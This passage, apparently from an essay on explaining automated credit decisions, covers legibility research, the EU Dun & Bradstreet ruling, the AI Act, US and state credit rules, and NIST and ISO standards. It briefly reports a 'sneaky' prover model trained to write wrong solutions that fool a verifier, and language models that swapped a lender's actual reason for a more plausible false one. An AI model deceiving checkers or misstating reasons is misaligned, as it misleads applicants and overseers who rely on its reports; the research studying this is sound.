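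This argument doesn't account for the difference between soundness and completeness. The statement "With a longer credit history and nothing else changed, you would have been approved" can be true even if the bank's program is a black box, and the bank can check it by rerunning the program with that one change. The statement is incomplete because it explains very little about how the program works, but it can still be sound.

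Certification wouldn't answer the applicant's question either. A certificate might show that a lending program is right about 95% of applicants, but someone whose record contains another person's missed payment needs to know what the program used in her case. Cartwright, a chemist at Oxford University, also warns in an essay for the OECD that if people stop expecting explanations, companies may stop trying to provide them. Still, a company that can't tell whether its explanation is true does better to give none. It can then admit that it doesn't know the reason, which is accurate and easy to understand.

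### What readable reasoning costs

Making a model's reasoning easier to follow could make its answers worse. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

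The researchers then trained the model through a game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to judge whether solutions were correct. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful solutions. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

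The helpful solutions were as readable as those from before the training, and they were correct much more often. But they were correct only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained only for accuracy. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a way to avoid most of this loss of accuracy. They trained one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right. A single model trained to do both got only 22.3% right. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also used small, old models on easy problems, so the loss could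 be quite different for the best current systems.

The larger problem is that their paper counts a rewritten solution as faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, whatever steps it takes. Kirchner and colleagues are also clear that legibility is about checking whether a solution is correct, and ignores how the model reasoned. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it. But a bank that used the same method would get a readable case for each refusal, written by a model that took no part in the decision. The bank's decision accuracy would be unchanged, but it would no longer have any assurance of explanation accuracy.

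### Giving the explanation in stages

Weld and Bansal's own solution is to let readers ask follow-up questions. A reader might start with a short explanation, then ask for more detail, compare the result with a different one, or change an input to see what happens. Each message can then be true without being complete.

There is some evidence that people absorb detail more easily when they can reveal it step by step. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a study of explanations about an AI system's training data, people who could do this took in much more than people who got a summary, and reported similar mental effort. People who saw all the details at once weren't consistently better at criticising the system than people who got a summary.

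Explaining in stages works only if readers know there is something to ask about. The applicant might ask how long her credit history needs to be, or whether the missed payment mattered, but she is unlikely to ask about her postcode. The bank would have to mention the postcode in the first letter.

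## What do existing laws and standards require?

In the European Union, a bank that left loan decisions to a program would probably have to tell the applicant that it had used her postcode. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made without human involvement. The leading case on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

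### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting".

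In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK couldn't tell from what the company had told her how it had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but CK received no new information. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless concluded that the company had done enough, and CK sued again.

The Vienna court that heard the new case saw signs of a more serious problem, that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was wrong as well as vague. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the profiling behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay even 10 euros a month.

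An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Most phone customers couldn't rebuild the score from this material, though a statistician probably could.

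The Court of Justice ruled that CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The Court added that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, may be enough.

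### What "meaningful" means

In paragraph 40 of the judgment, the Court compared the word "meaningful" in several translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", and the Romanian one means "relevant". The Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't pick the one that suits it. Together with the words "actually applied", this reading comes very close to Reiter's demand for explanations that are accurate, useful and easy to comprehend.

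The bank's coded calculation is accurate but unintelligible, and its letter blaming the applicant's income is false, so neither would satisfy this ruling. The letter saying that a longer credit history would have raised her score to 42 is harder to judge. It contains the kind of counterfactual that the Court suggested, but it doesn't tell her that the bank also used her missed payment, her income and her postcode. The Court requires the explanation to make clear which of her personal data the bank used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, adds "and how they have been used".

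So a letter may tell an applicant how to get a loan and still not satisfy the law. The bank could fix this by adding one sentence: "Your missed payment and your postcode also lowered your score, and your income raised it."

### Who checks that the explanation is true?

The Vienna court also asked whether CK should receive enough information to check the explanation herself. It warned that otherwise companies could give people incorrect information, and the right would be useless.

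The Court of Justice dealt with only part of this worry. CK can see the data held about her and check that they are correct. She can also see the credit profile that led to the refusal, and Dun & Bradstreet has to explain why that profile differs from the result she was given. But the Court didn't say that an explanation must contain enough information for its reader to test it.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case.

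This arrangement could help nonexperts, because an authority can hire someone who can rerun the program. The GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for their work. But under the judgment, their task is to decide how much to disclose, and they aren't expressly required to check that the explanation matches the program. They may also have no reason to look unless somebody complains. CK had good reason to be suspicious, because she was refused despite a very good score. An applicant who reads that her income was too low has no such contradiction to point to.

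Checking can also take a long time. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won her first case, and left the Vienna court to apply the ruling.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a second right to an explanation. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on these laws, quotes the main provision, Article 86, which applies to decisions based on the output of the "high-risk" AI systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job candidates. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

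The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender does. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU, says the new right applies even when a person makes the final decision.

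Legal researchers disagree about how much Article 86 adds. *Déjà vu?*, an article comparing the two laws, concludes that Article 86 gives people complementary protection. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, thinks its practical significance is limited, partly because other parts of the AI Act require high-risk systems to be fairly transparent. However, those transparency requirements don't apply yet.

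In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems listed in the annex now apply from 2 December 2027. The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), does not change Article 86. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

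Read literally, the Act has given people this right since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. Developers' duty to give their customers the information they need to understand an AI system's output is also delayed, so a bank might owe an applicant an explanation while its supplier has no duty under the Act to help. SRD Rechtsanwälte, another law firm, advises companies to check the date of each obligation rather than assume that everything has been postponed.

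A newer right may be more useful to a loan applicant. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing. As SmarterArticles notes, the processing only has to be "involved", so the right applies even if an employee signed the letter. Applicants can also ask for a person to step in and for a review of the decision.

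### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, mainly under two federal rules, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "Your score was below our limit" would be unlawful on its own, because under Regulation B failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a sufficient reason.

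The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit to describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of a car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. A lender would break this rule if its language model replaced a strange reason with a more sensible one, as several models did in the experiments by Van den Bulck and colleagues.

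The commentary sets a much lower standard for usefulness. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The same omission left an earlier applicant unable to tell whether she had too many credit accounts or too few.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The commentary allows a lender to compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose that those people lost 12 points on average for their credit history and 3 for missed payments, and gained 5 for income:

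50 − 12 − 3 + 5 = 40

The applicant lost 22 points for her short credit history, 10 more than the applicants she was compared with, and 14 for the missed payment, 11 more than they did. This method therefore ranks the missed payment first, but only a longer credit history would have got her the loan. Both reasons are true, and a lawful notice could list both, but the missed payment is the less useful one for someone who wants to reapply.

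Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people find mistakes in the data. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. If the missed payment was somebody else's, this is probably her best chance of finding out. Federal agencies enforce both laws, and applicants can also sue.

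### Colorado and California

Two states have rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither set was in force in early December 2026.

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broader AI law from 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers programs that materially influence decisions about matters such as loans, jobs, housing and health care. The official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says a company must describe the program's role in plain language within 30 days of a decision against someone.

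In the version of Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) that the Colorado Senate amended on 6 May, a company has to describe its decision and the part that the program played in it. It could arguably comply without explaining the applicant's score, by writing, "We refused your loan. A computer program scored your application, and we relied mainly on the score." The applicant has to make a separate request to learn what types of personal data the program used and where they came from. The company can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. Unlike in the EU, it doesn't have to give them to a third party who decides whether she should see them.

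She can also ask a person to review the decision. The bill requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the main factors behind the program's output, but it doesn't clearly entitle the applicant to know those factors herself. This matters less for loans, because federal law still requires lenders to give reasons. Federal law doesn't require an equivalent notice for job applicants.

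The details depend on rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by 1 January. The rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the attorney general's office held a public hearing. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

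Enforcement may start later still. It was suspended in October because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. According to LawFuel, a legal news site, xAI has 28 days after the rules are final to ask for an injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy organisation EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries and that individuals can't sue, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

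Of the two states, California has rules that apply to fewer systems but give people more information, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only programs that make a significant decision without real human involvement. People affected can ask how the program processed their information, including its parameters and output, and how the business used that output. Businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to someone with the authority to overturn it.

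How much this helps nonexperts will depend on how businesses describe the parameters. For example, "CH08 −22" gives a parameter and its effect, but most applicants couldn't understand it.

### Two voluntary standards

For the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for systems that are meant to explain themselves:

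- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people it is intended for can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why or how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or incomprehensible explanation would meet it. Phillips and colleagues treat usefulness as part of being meaningful rather than as a separate principle, because what people need from an explanation depends on who they are and why they want it. The fourth principle requires more than most of the laws do. For example, a program that classifies birds should be able to report that a picture of an apple contains no bird. Likewise, the cancer calculator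 based on data from Americans should warn the woman in Delhi that its figure may not apply to her, or give her no figure.

NIST's report acknowledges that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. A detailed explanation may be accurate but less useful and accessible to some readers, while a short one may be easy to understand, but it "would not fully characterize the system". Phillips and colleagues compare this with a neuroscientist who explains a finding in full to a colleague and in outline to a student. They therefore want measures of accuracy to allow for different levels of detail.

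This flexibility is reasonable if it only lets a short explanation leave things out. But a company could also take it as permission to simplify a refusal until the stated reason is no longer true, and the principle doesn't clearly rule this out.

ISO 24495-1, an international plain language standard published in 2023, covers documents of all kinds. Under its four tests, readers should get the information they need, find it easily, understand it easily and be able to use it. Under the standard, a document is assessed by how well it works for its readers, not by readability formulas. The standard recommends testing documents on the people who will read them.

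The second test covers a problem that research on AI explanations mostly ignores, because participants usually have the explanation in front of them. A bank could write an excellent explanation but put it on the fourth page of a letter, after the legal notices. However, none of the four tests requires the content to be true. The letter that gives the applicant's income as the reason could still pass a trial with readers if they found that reason quickly, understood it and knew what to do next.

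The table compares the rules and standards as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or standard | Accuracy | Usefulness | Comprehension | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (in force) | Must describe what the company actually did | Must help the person contest the decision | Concise and intelligible | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 (start date open to dispute) | No separate test | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | National authorities |
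| US federal credit rules (in force) | Reasons must match the factors actually used | Specific reasons, but not how each one counted | Clear and conspicuous notice | Federal agencies and courts |
| Colorado (from January 2027, enforcement suspended) | No separate test | Role of the program, with a right to human review | Plain language | Attorney general |
| California (from January 2027) | Must describe how the program processed the person's data | Parameters, output and how the business used it, on request | Easy to read and understand | State privacy agency and attorney general |
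| NIST principles (voluntary) | Must correctly reflect the system's reasons or process | Depends on audience and purpose | Intended readers understand it | Nobody in particular |
| ISO 24495-1 (voluntary) | None | Readers get what they need and can use it | Readers can find and understand it | The writer, preferably with readers |

Of these laws and standards, only ISO 24495-1 recommends testing a document on its readers, and it is also the only one that doesn't address how AI systems work. A company could follow both it and the GDPR, since an accurate explanation can also be tested on readers. But the GDPR ruling doesn't require a company to show that anyone has understood its explanations.

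### Can a lawful explanation show that a decision was wrong?

SmarterArticles describes several papers from 2026 which argue that a company can obey these laws and still leave people unable to tell whether it treated them correctly. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, argues that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany conclude that the most popular methods of explanation can't reveal whether a decision was wrong, for mathematical reasons.

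Feature attributions can't show whether a loan refusal was mistaken. SHAP calculates its values from the program and the data that go into it. Suppose the program refuses two applicants with identical records, only one of whom would have repaid the loan. Both get the same score and the same SHAP values, so the values can't distinguish the mistaken refusal from the correct one. A counterfactual has the same limitation, since the same change would have got either applicant the loan. A more accurate method of explanation wouldn't help, because whether someone would have repaid is not a fact about the program.

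The argument is sound, but it assumes that an explanation is meant to prove the decision right or wrong. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly if they don't understand the reasons for it. A loan applicant often knows things that the bank doesn't. If she has had a credit card for six years and reads that her credit history is only eight months long, she can see that the record is wrong, and she gets the loan once the bank corrects it.

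For this purpose, the explanation must be true. If an applicant wrongly believes that the bank refused her because of her income, when the reason was her credit history, she will send in her payslips and nobody will check the credit history. The explanation must also mention factors that counted against her but didn't change the result. If her credit history includes a missed payment that belongs to somebody else, removing it won't get her this loan, but she still has good reason to want it corrected before another lender sees it.

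A decision is harder to contest when the data are correct but the rule may be unfair. The applicant may suspect that her postcode counts against her because of who lives there. The explanation she receives can show that the program used her postcode, but not that it treats one group worse than another. Arcuschin and colleagues needed thousands of applications to detect such patterns in language models. The applicant has only her own decision, but a regulator can ask a bank for thousands.

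She may also have a good argument that the program can't take into account. Perhaps her credit history is short because she moved from another country, where she borrowed for ten years and always paid on time. She can learn from the explanation which point to argue, but someone at the bank has to consider her argument. The right to an explanation is therefore much more useful when it comes with a right to human review, as it does under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

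The reviewer may not be a reliable safeguard, though. Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers, and a bank employee could easily accept a refusal because the reasons given for it sound plausible. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 is meant to prevent this. In the Senate's version, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". For the applicant from abroad, that could mean reading her foreign bank statements before looking at the score.
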